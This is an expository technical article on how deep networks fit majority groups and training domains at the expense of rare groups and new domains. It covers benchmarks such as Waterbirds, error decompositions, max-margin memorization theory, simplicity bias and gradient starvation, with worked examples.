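# Overfitting to majority groups and training domains in deep networks, and how it lowers accuracy under distribution shift

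## What the problem is and how it differs from classical overfitting

A deep neural network can become more accurate on data like its training data but less accurate on rare kinds of examples within that data, or on data from a source absent from its training data. Researchers often call this overfitting to the majority group or to the training domain. The term extends the classical notion of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training sample and loses accuracy on new examples of every kind.

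*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. That rule also works for new patients at the original hospitals, so an ordinary test on fresh scans from those hospitals would not expose it.

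### Groups, features and domains

Practitioners usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimization (ERM). They look for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Every example has equal weight, so a group that makes up 95% of the data contributes 95% of the terms in the sum. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives this as the reason ERM can do well on average but poorly on minority groups.

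The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds appear against forest.

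Label and background together define four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, and the two mismatched combinations are the minority groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 (1.2%) show waterbirds on land.

The bird is a core feature, meaning it predicts the label in every group. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in most of the training data but fails in the minority groups. A network that classified images by background alone would be right on about 95% of the training images and wrong on every minority image. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, alongside the average. Waterbirds is still in use, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a baseline worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for ERM, in a single run.

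Four other datasets recur in this literature.

- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities to sort by hair colour, and only 1,387 of them show blond men.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and because words like "never" usually accompany contradiction, entailment with a negation is the smallest group (1,521 of 206,175 training pairs).
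- CivilComments has about 448,000 online comments to classify as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic identities as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17 has about 456,000 patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the network must detect tumours in patches from a hospital absent from its training data.

Whether an example belongs to a majority can depend on its class. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) points out that in language-inference data like MultiNLI, sentences with negation words are majority examples of contradiction but minority examples of entailment. A minority group usually has the lowest test accuracy, but *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) notes exceptions.

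In Camelyon17, each hospital is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own characteristics. A camera or a drawing style can also define a domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats training and test data as mixtures of domains in different proportions. It calls the problem subpopulation shift when every test domain also occurs in training, even if rarely, and domain generalization when none of them do. Some real problems fall in between, for example when a test hospital contributed only a handful of scans to the training data.

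In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution, such as data from a new hospital.

### How the average can rise while a group gets worse

Suppose that a majority makes up 95% of the data and a minority 5%, and that the held-out examples come in the same proportions. The accuracies in this example are invented. At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from partway through training) accuracy is 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority. At a later checkpoint it is 97% and 40%. ID accuracy is then

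- early: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%
- late: 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%

Average accuracy rose by 5.65 points, while minority accuracy fell by 20. With these group proportions, each one-point gain in majority accuracy offsets a 19-point loss in minority accuracy. Even if minority accuracy had dropped to zero, the later average would have been 92.15%, still higher than the earlier one.

Average accuracy on real datasets is about as insensitive to changes in worst-group accuracy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares several ways of evening out class sizes on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Except for the method that discards data, the choice of method changed average accuracy only modestly and worst-group accuracy much more. Because the comparison is between training methods, it is not evidence that accuracy falls during training.

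### Why held-out data from the same source cannot reveal the problem

The table compares the pattern with classical overfitting and with a third case that people easily confuse with it. The entries describe how accuracy changes as training continues.

| | Training accuracy | ID accuracy | Minority or new-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical overfitting | up | down | down |
| Overfitting to a majority or training domain | up | up | down |
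| Constant gap | up | up | up, but lower |

Engineers guard against classical overfitting by holding out some data and stopping training when performance on it starts to worsen. This works because accidental details, such as a smudge on one photograph, do not recur, so memorizing them does not help a network on the held-out data. But a water background accompanies 95% of the waterbirds in a held-out sample, just as it did in training, so a network that relies on it more heavily can score better on both. Similarly, a language model whose in-distribution test loss kept falling during fine-tuning would pass this check at every checkpoint, regardless of how its performance changed on other distributions.

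Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by where they fail. Rules that solve the training examples but fail on new examples from the same distribution use what they call overfitting features. Rules that also solve those new examples and fail only when the distribution changes use shortcut features.

One toy dataset has pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A small network trained on it learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions varied. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all solve the original task, and testing on more data from the same distribution cannot distinguish them.

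Training estimates risk using only in-domain data, so it leaves out-of-distribution performance undetermined by definition, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain could behave very differently in deployment, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. Preferring simple rules does not necessarily help, because the shortest rule that fits the training domain may use a pattern specific to that domain instead of the intended mechanism, according to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026).

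This claim needs a qualification for rare groups, because held-out data do contain a few of their members. A thousand held-out images in the training proportions of Waterbirds would include about 12 waterbirds on land. If those images were labeled by group, accuracy on them could be computed separately, but with a true accuracy of 60% the standard error would be about 14 points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets, then weighted the groups by their training proportions when reporting average accuracy. Accuracy at an unseen hospital cannot be computed separately, because the held-out data contain no examples from it.

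Large networks often do not follow the course of training described in the first row of the table. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) discusses double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. A network can thus fit its training data perfectly and still have high ID accuracy. Because ID accuracy is an average, it can be high even when accuracy on a small group is very low.

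A constant gap may have nothing to do with the majority. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of having a weapon had one. Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training a model specifically on the worst-off groups did not narrow the gap. Koh and colleagues think the gap arose because the records for those groups were noisier.

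### Two routes to failure in a rare group

For any group *g*, test error splits into two parts:

$$E_{\mathrm{test}}(g) = E_{\mathrm{train}}(g) + \Delta_g, \qquad \Delta_g = E_{\mathrm{test}}(g) - E_{\mathrm{train}}(g)$$

The second part is the group generalization gap, which equals the group's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. A group's test error is by definition its training error plus this gap, so a group with high test error must have high training error, a large gap, or some of each.

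High training error on a group means that training fit the other groups at its expense. ERM minimizes the average error over groups, weighted by group size. In Waterbirds, misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land adds only 56/4,795, or 1.2 percentage points, to the training error. If something prevents the network from fitting every example, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or stopping training early, failing on the smallest groups raises the average error least.

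A large gap between a group's training and test error points to memorization, which means fitting examples through details that don't generalize to similar new ones. An overparameterized model, one large enough to fit every training example, can reach zero training error on all groups, so each group's gap then equals its test error. Such a network might classify by background and memorize the exceptions one by one. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that training then no longer pushes the network to learn the core feature, because the training loss is already zero. Chance also affects small groups more. Sagawa and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a group's gap shrinks with the square root of its size, so a group with a hundredth as many examples has a gap ten times as large.

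Test accuracy alone cannot show whether a network sacrificed a minority group or memorized its training images. A network that classifies purely by background gets every minority image wrong in both training and testing, so the gap between its training and test accuracy on the minority is zero. If it also memorizes the minority's training images, its training accuracy on them rises to 100% while its accuracy on new ones stays at zero, and the gap becomes 100 points. This matters for remedies such as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average. Group DRO has minority training loss to reduce in the first network but almost none in the second. Sagawa and colleagues produced both situations on Waterbirds with ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 100% in training and 60.0% in testing under standard settings, but 35.7% and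 21.3% under a strong regularization penalty.

Both parts can be large in the same network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies on the four Waterbirds groups for ResNet-50, a common image network, trained with ERM. These accuracies give the following errors, in percentage points.

| Group | Training error | Generalization gap | Test error |
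|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 2.66 | 0.36 | 3.02 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 2.37 | 1.37 | 3.74 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 52.17 | 12.15 | 64.32 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 30.36 | 12.66 | 43.02 |

You et al. emphasize memorization and have some direct evidence for it. Switching off the two or three most influential channels in the network changed minority training accuracy by up to 12 points, compared with about 2 for the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) likewise finds on CelebA that minority predictions flip after fewer neurons are removed than majority predictions do. Yet in the Waterbirds network, most of the minority's test error was already present in training (52 of 64 points for landbirds on water, and 30 of 43 for waterbirds on land). Landbirds on water had the highest error but were not the smallest group.

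### A domain with no training examples

A hospital that contributed no scans has no training error, so the split by group does not apply to it. Its error can still be divided by way of the training domains:

$$E_{\mathrm{new}} = E_{\mathrm{train}} + (E_{\mathrm{ID}} - E_{\mathrm{train}}) + (E_{\mathrm{new}} - E_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

Classical overfitting enlarges the middle term. Dependence on features of the training domains enlarges the last term, but so does anything that makes the new domain inherently harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, and a model would do worse there even if all its training images came from those regions. Where they can, they therefore keep the test data fixed and compare a model trained without the new domain to one trained partly on it.

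Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, examine the last term more closely. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a simple classifier and distinguish four reasons it may do poorly in a new domain. First, the features may not separate the classes in the new domain under any classifier, which they describe as a feature extractor overfitted to the training domains. Second, the features may separate the classes within each domain, but so differently that no single classifier works for both old and new domains. They call this a milder form of overfitting. Third, a classifier that works for both may exist, but training did not find it. Fourth, the network may never have fitted the training domains well. The main cause varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of regularization and the length of training. Poor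 accuracy at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the features are at fault.

### Two meanings of "degradation"

Researchers use "degradation" for three comparisons. The first is within a single training run, where accuracy on some group or domain is lower at a later checkpoint than at an earlier one. The second is within a finished model, where accuracy on the group or domain is lower than ID accuracy. Koh and colleagues use the word in this second sense when they write that shifts degrade performance. In the invented example, the minority's accuracy falls 20 points between checkpoints, while the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 57. A run with a constant gap ends with a shortfall even though accuracy never fell during training. The third comparison is between finished models of increasing size, as in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates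 spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Worse results at larger sizes do not show whether any of those models got worse while training.

The term "overfitting to the majority" applies best when accuracy rises on the majority and falls on the minority between the same two checkpoints. In that case, the network is fitting the majority, and further fitting does harm, as "overfitting" implies. The term is loose when it describes only an accuracy gap between the groups at the end of training, because accuracy on the minority may have been improving throughout.

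The term "overfitting to the majority" fits even less well where memorization is the cause. In the network of You and colleagues, training and test accuracy on the majority differ by about one point or less, so in the classical sense the network overfits mainly the minority. LaBonte and colleagues also point to the minority. When they sampled the rarer class more often to balance the classes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training went on, and they believe this happened because the network overfit the few minority examples it saw repeatedly.

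Some work on unseen domains uses "overfitting" in its classical sense. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) use it this way in *SWAD*, a method for averaging a network's parameters over part of its training run. They say a network overfits when its validation loss rises after a few epochs (passes through the training data). They measure that loss on the training domains, so their usage matches the first row of the table, even though their goal is accuracy on a domain the network has never seen.

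## Mathematical analyses of why networks fit the majority and memorize the rest

A network large enough to fit every training example might classify all the birds by shape, or it might classify most of them by background and memorize the exceptions. Both solutions have zero training error, so that error cannot explain why training produces one rather than the other. Researchers have studied the question in models simple enough to analyze by hand, mostly linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Most of their theorems explain why minority accuracy is low at the end of training, and only a few describe accuracy falling during training.

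### The memorization argument

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Its margin on an example is that sum times the correct label, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right. Gradient descent trains the classifier by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If some classifier can fit all the training data, long training with the usual logistic loss brings the weights, up to their overall scale, to the solution of

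$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

The max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights of all classifiers with a margin of at least 1 on every example. In their 2020 study of overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to explain why a large model may rely on a spurious feature.

Each example in their linear model has three kinds of features. The core feature equals the label plus random noise with variance σ²<sub>core</sub>. The spurious feature equals the spurious attribute, such as the background, plus noise with variance σ²<sub>spu</sub>. The remaining *N* features are pure noise. When *N* is large, the noise patterns of any two examples are nearly orthogonal, so the model can memorize an example by putting weight on its noise pattern, which hardly affects the predictions for other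 examples. Every memorized example adds to the sum of squared weights, so minimizing that sum favors classifiers that memorize few examples.

Two properties of the data determine how much memorizing each solution requires:

$$p_{\mathrm{maj}} = \frac{n_{\mathrm{maj}}}{n}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{s:c}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

The majority fraction *p*<sub>maj</sub> is the share of training examples whose spurious attribute matches the label. The spurious-core information ratio *r*<sub>s:c</sub> is high when the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. A classifier that relies on a nearly noiseless spurious feature needs to memorize only the minority examples, while one that relies on a noisy core feature must memorize some examples from every group. With σ²<sub>core</sub> = 1, for instance, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of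 examples.

Sagawa and colleagues turn this comparison into bounds on the squared weights, where the γs are constants and σ²<sub>noise</sub> measures the size of the noise patterns:

$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The amount a classifier must memorize grows with the number of minority examples if it uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the core feature. The theorem extends this argument to classifiers that use both features. If at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority, the spurious feature is nearly noiseless and *N* is large enough, then worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing. Without any noise features, the classifier cannot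 memorize, and its worst-group error can be below 1/4 if the loss gives each group equal total weight.

Weighting the groups makes no difference to the large model, because the max-margin problem requires a margin of 1 on every example, whatever its weight in the loss.

The theorem describes only the final classifier, not how it changes during training. It also assumes a minority far rarer than the 5% in Waterbirds and takes the core and spurious features as given, whereas a deep network has to learn them from pixels. The evidence beyond the linear model comes from the same authors, who found the same pattern in simulations and in networks of increasing width.

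### A worked example

A dataset of 100 examples illustrates the arithmetic. Each example has a core feature of size 1, whose sign always matches the label, and a spurious feature of size 5, whose sign matches the label in the majority but is reversed in the minority. Each example also has a private feature of size 8 that is zero in all the others. Using the core feature requires large weights here because the feature is small, whereas in the model of Sagawa and colleagues it requires them because the feature is noisy.

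Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1, which gives a squared norm of 1² = 1. The spurious feature needs a weight of only 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, and this contributes 0.04 to the squared norm. But it gives every minority example a margin of −1. Raising that margin to +1 takes a contribution of 2 from the example's private feature, which requires a weight of 2/8 = 0.25 and adds 0.0625 to the squared norm for each minority example. With 5 minority examples the total is 0.04 + 5 × 0.0625 = 0.35, so relying on the spurious feature gives a smaller norm than relying on the core feature. With 50 the total is 3.17, so relying on the core feature gives the smaller norm.

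The true optimum combines these pure strategies, putting some weight on the core feature, the spurious feature and the private features. The table gives the objective value of each solution and the margin of the optimal classifier on a new minority example.

| Minority examples out of 100 | Cost, core only | Cost, spurious plus memorizing | Cost of the optimum | Margin on a new minority example |
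|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.17 | 0.61 | +0.61 |

With 5 minority examples, the core feature adds 0.25 to the margin on a new minority example and the spurious feature subtracts 0.66. The new example's private feature has no weight because it appeared in no training example. The classifier gets the new example wrong, although it fits all five minority examples in the training set. A new majority example has a margin of 0.91. With 50 minority examples, the spurious feature gets no weight, and the classifier is right on new examples from every group. The switch occurs between 12 and 13 minority examples.

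### What happens when memorization is impossible

Without the private features, a classifier trained on the same dataset ignores the spurious feature, even with 95 majority examples and only 5 minority ones. If the core feature contributes *c* and the spurious feature contributes *b*, fitting the majority requires *c* + *b* ≥ 1 and fitting the minority requires *c* − *b* ≥ 1. The smallest contributions that satisfy both are *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.

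Bayat and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Each example in their setup has a core feature, a spurious feature and *d* example-specific noise features. A factor γ enlarges the spurious feature so that training picks it up faster. The spurious attribute matches the label in a fraction ρ of the training data but in only half of the test data. For ρ above 0.501, they analyze a linear classifier trained by ERM with a vanishing penalty on large weights as the number of examples grows. The classifier fits all its training data, but its predictions on new data depend on the noise.

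- If the example-specific noise shrinks to zero, the classifier relies only on the core feature, and its accuracy on new examples approaches 100%.
- If the noise stays above some fixed level, the classifier predicts the spurious attribute. Its accuracy therefore approaches 100% on new majority examples and zero on new minority examples.

The second result also requires enough noise features for different examples to have nearly orthogonal patterns (*d* much larger than log *n*). In addition, it requires the spurious feature to be large compared with the noise, with γ much larger than σ<sub>ε</sub>√(*d*/*m*), where σ<sub>ε</sub> is the size of the noise and *m* is the number of majority examples.

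The theorem concerns only the final classifier, but a simulation with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5 follows the training, both with and without example-specific noise. In both cases, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and fitted the majority. Without the noise, longer training then raised minority accuracy, because most of the remaining loss came from the minority, and reducing it shifted weight to the core feature until the classifier was right on both groups. With the noise, the classifier fitted the minority through the noise features instead, and accuracy on new minority examples did not recover.

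Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation alone does not always cause poor generalization, and that the harm comes from its combination with memorization. This conclusion depends on their core feature reliably predicting the label. If the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature supplies information that the core feature lacks, so the classifier with the best average accuracy uses both. A model that cannot memorize can then still do badly on the minority.

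### Geometric and statistical skews

Object shape determines the label almost perfectly in many image datasets, yet networks trained on them often rely on the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for causes that operate even in such easy tasks. They set five conditions:

- The core features determine the label perfectly in every domain.
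- Their distribution is the same in every domain.
- Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core features.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +*B* and −*B*.
- Core and spurious features occupy separate input coordinates.

Without its private features, the dataset in the last subsection meets all five conditions, and its max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Real data must therefore contain something that this version lacks.

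One missing factor is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. They fitted max-margin classifiers to the core features of handwritten digits and of small photographs from CIFAR-10, and in both cases the size of the weights grew with the number of training examples. Let ‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖ be the size of the weights needed to separate the whole dataset by its core features, and ‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖ the size needed for the minority alone. Because the minority has few examples, ‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖ is much smaller than ‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖. The classifier that separates the data with the smallest weights therefore uses the spurious feature for the majority and adds just enough weight on the core features to separate the minority. That small additional weight has the same role as the private features in the worked example.

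For *B* = 1, and leaving out small correction terms, their theorem bounds the spurious weight:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1$$

If ‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖ is 4% of ‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If the ratio is 80%, the spurious weight is at most 0.25 and the margin stays positive.

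The theorem assumes that the weights grow, as observed in experiments, and the authors only guess that this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult examples. The theorem also concerns the max-margin classifier, which training reaches only in the limit of infinite time, so the low accuracy it predicts is the final accuracy.

A statistical skew affects training stopped after a finite time, and it operates even when there is no geometric skew. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first update adds up their features with equal weight. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction *p* of the examples, this update moves the spurious weight by an amount proportional to (2*p* − 1)*B*. Later updates can undo the move, but they become very small because the loss on every example is shrinking. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the contribution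 of the spurious feature relative to the core features declines only as fast as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and that it declines more slowly for larger *p*:

$$\frac{a(p)}{\ln t} \lesssim R(t) \lesssim \frac{b(p)}{\ln t}, \qquad a(p) = \ln(1+p) - \ln\!\big(1+\sqrt{p-p^2}\big), \qquad b(p) = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

Here *R*(*t*) is the contribution of the spurious feature divided by that of the core features, and ≲ means "at most" up to a constant factor. Both *a* and *b* are zero when *p* = 0.5 and grow with *p*. At this rate, halving *R*(*t*) requires squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

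The simplest case can be solved exactly. Suppose the core and spurious features both have size 1, the loss on an example with margin *m* is e<sup>−*m*</sup>, and the weights start at zero and change continuously. The majority margin at time *t* is then ln(1 + 2*pt*), and the minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*). With *p* = 0.95, this gives the following values.

| Training time *t* | Majority margin | Minority margin | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
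|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 7.55 | 4.62 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.46 | 11.51 | 0.11 |

Both margins rise throughout training, and the classifier is correct on the minority from the start. The leftover spurious weight lowers accuracy only if the spurious feature becomes stronger in a new domain. If the spurious feature has size 5 instead, the first update pushes the minority margin below zero, and later updates have to raise it again. In both cases, the theory predicts slow improvement after the initial phase.

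Real data usually have both skews. To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared once with each value of the spurious feature, then duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

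Under the five conditions, a linear classifier trained on data with neither skew does not rely on the spurious feature. The paper does not extend this result to deep networks on harder tasks, where other causes are also likely, according to the paper. One of its experiments suggests how varied these causes can be. A network was trained on photographs of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. Its accuracy fell by about 20% or more when all the test photographs were green.

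### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The max-margin argument compares finished solutions. Another group of analyses asks which feature a network learns first, and what happens to the others afterwards.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple decision rules when more complex ones would also fit. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. The simplest features need one piece, and a coordinate along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

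"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes experiments with networks trained on data in which simple and complex features each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples and measured accuracy again. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had essentially no effect. Similarly, networks trained on images with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck, relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

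Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature noisy, so that using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. Simplicity bias therefore lowered ID accuracy too in that experiment, so it does not always produce the pattern in which ID accuracy rises while accuracy elsewhere falls.

The mathematical results cover a narrower setting than these experiments. Shah and colleagues prove simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, on stylized data with one feature that separates the classes with a single cut, another that arranges them in three bands, and some noise. Most demonstrations also depend on datasets with hand-built features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) therefore define the bias rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and establish it for the same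 kind of network.

Simplicity bias is most relevant to unseen domains. If a spurious feature predicts the label in every training example, there is no minority group for which it fails, and relying on it does not raise the training loss. Accuracy in a domain where the feature fails will be low from the time the network learns the feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also be harmful when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex than another.

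In gradient starvation, learning one feature slows the learning of another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyzes a class where one feature appears in every example and another in only some, and finds that the network learns the rarer feature more slowly. This happens because the logistic loss makes an example's influence on the next update proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>), where *m* is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

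Suppose that 95 majority and 5 minority examples all start with a margin of zero. Each pushes the network toward the core feature with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50. Once the network has learned the spurious feature, the majority examples might have margins of 5 and the minority examples margins of −5. Each majority example then pushes with a strength of about 0.007 and each minority example with about 0.993, for group totals of about 0.6 and 5. The combined push has dropped to about a ninth of what it was, and most of it comes from the minority. If the network can memorize those five examples, most of the remaining push disappears too.

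*Gradient Starvation* (2020) makes this precise for very wide networks whose output stays approximately linear in their parameters during training, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the strength of feature *i* in the training data, and *z<sub>j</sub>*\* the response of the fully trained network to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

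so that strengthening one feature in the data weakens the trained network's response to the other. The accompanying theorem establishes this for a task with two classes and two features, where feature 1 is stronger and some examples contain both. The derivative compares networks trained on different data. It does not show that the response to the weaker feature declines during a training run.

In a small experiment in the same work, slightly shifting the training points made two classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then did not use the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers did not change this. Starvation can also be benign when the dominant feature is equally reliable in the test data, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that it might overfit. This helps explain why ID accuracy does not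 suffer.

The effect on the core feature depends on how often it agrees with the spurious feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) analyzes networks that learn parities, meaning whether the number of active inputs in a set is odd or even. Once the network has learned the spurious parity, the gradient for the core parity is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without a spurious correlation, where λ is the share of examples in which the two parities agree. At λ = 0.95, the gradient is 0.19 times as large. This estimate applies to one stage of training, and the paper does not analyze the whole run.

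### The course of training in two-layer networks

Newer analyses follow the weights of small nonlinear networks from the start of training. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study a two-layer convolutional network. Each of its images consists of three patches in any order: a core feature of strength β<sub>c</sub>, a spurious feature of strength β<sub>s</sub> and noise. The network cubes its internal signals, and as a result its alignment *x* with either feature grows roughly as

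$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2$$

where η is the learning rate and *A* depends on the strength of the feature and the sizes of the groups. Growth of this kind magnifies small differences. Suppose that two features start equal and one has twice the coefficient *A* of the other. By the time the faster one is growing without limit, the slower one has only doubled.

The network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if β<sub>c</sub>³ < β<sub>s</sub>³(2α − 1), where α is the majority's share of the training data. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature. Deng and colleagues prove that by the end of an initial phase the network has learned the spurious feature but barely learned the core feature, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly even when the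 groups are unequal. The theorem covers only the initial phase, so it does not rule out a later recovery.

An untrained network gets about half the examples right in a task with two classes, so a drop to zero is a real decline. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove that the loss on the minority rises at this point in a related model. Their network starts with an expected margin of zero on every example, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>, then early in training the majority has positive margins and a loss below log 2, while the minority has negative margins and a loss above it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that the same early split occurs in a two-layer network, where the outputs alone nearly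 separate a large majority from a small minority.

The length of that initial period is unspecified, and the result holds in the neural tangent kernel regime. It also describes accuracy on the minority falling from chance, whereas "overfitting to the majority" suggests a network that first learns to classify the minority and later loses the ability.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze a two-layer network over much longer training and without the linear approximation. Each input consists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), which no linear classifier can represent. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label except in a minority of examples, a fraction λ of the data. The network sees new examples at every step, so it cannot memorize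 any of them.

At first the weights on the spurious and core features both grow geometrically, but the spurious one has a head start that increases with *d*, so the network soon classifies by the spurious feature alone. In the longer phase that follows, majority examples have large margins and therefore small gradients, which slows the growth of the spurious feature and almost entirely suppresses the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after about as many steps as a network needs to learn XOR without a spurious feature, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as *d* grows.

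The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the minority's share must itself shrink toward zero. A fixed share leads to a different outcome. The growth of the spurious weight is proportional to

$$1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}$$

where γ̄ is the average size of the margins. This reaches zero when γ̄ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), or about 2.9 for λ = 0.05. Past that point the spurious weight stops growing or shrinks, while the minority's high loss continues to drive the network toward the core feature. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It did not forget the spurious feature, and separate sets of neurons carried the two features.

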